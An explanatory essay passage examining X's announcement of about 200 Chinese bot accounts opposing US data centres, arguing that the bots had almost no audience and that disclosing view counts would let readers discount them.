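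Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, could check part of X's announcement because Clemson keeps its own archive of suspended X accounts. He searched it for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. X's announcement had 3.2 million views. His search may have missed some of the 200 accounts, but X has published nothing to show that the others got more engagement.

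X may not have found a new operation. At least two of its example images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report on the Chinese operation it had banned from ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). OpenAI had found little sign that anyone noticed those posts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said of the argument over data centres that "the debate existed already".

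Politicians and investors drew a different conclusion. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, who said foreign psychological operations were dividing Americans and that "it has been working". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China". The article also mocks a pollster who had described the opposition as organic.

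Polls support the pollster's view. In early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in a survey from February and March. Pollsters question a sample of people, so fake accounts could have affected the result only by persuading real people, and hardly anyone had seen these accounts.

Real opponents had already had to answer such accusations. In May Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge planned data centre in Utah, claimed to have found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, along with some of their current and former staff. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), NPR found no evidence of Chinese money, and the nonprofit's 2024 revenue was around $200,000, about the same as in earlier years. After X's announcement,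 the publisher of the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site, had to deny any connection with the bots because the bots had shared one of its articles.

The publisher was in the same position as a site owner in 2012 whose pages had spam links pointing to them. If bots on one side of a debate discredit that side, anyone can damage an opponent by buying bots that support the opponent's view. There is no evidence that this happened here, but 200 X accounts cost only €2.60 at the prices NATO's researchers recorded.

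Discounting removes the incentive in this case too. Readers who know how many fake posts there were, and how many people saw them, can discount them and judge the remaining opinions as they otherwise would have. X told readers how many accounts it had suspended but not how many views their posts had received, which made the 200 accounts look like a large part of the opposition.
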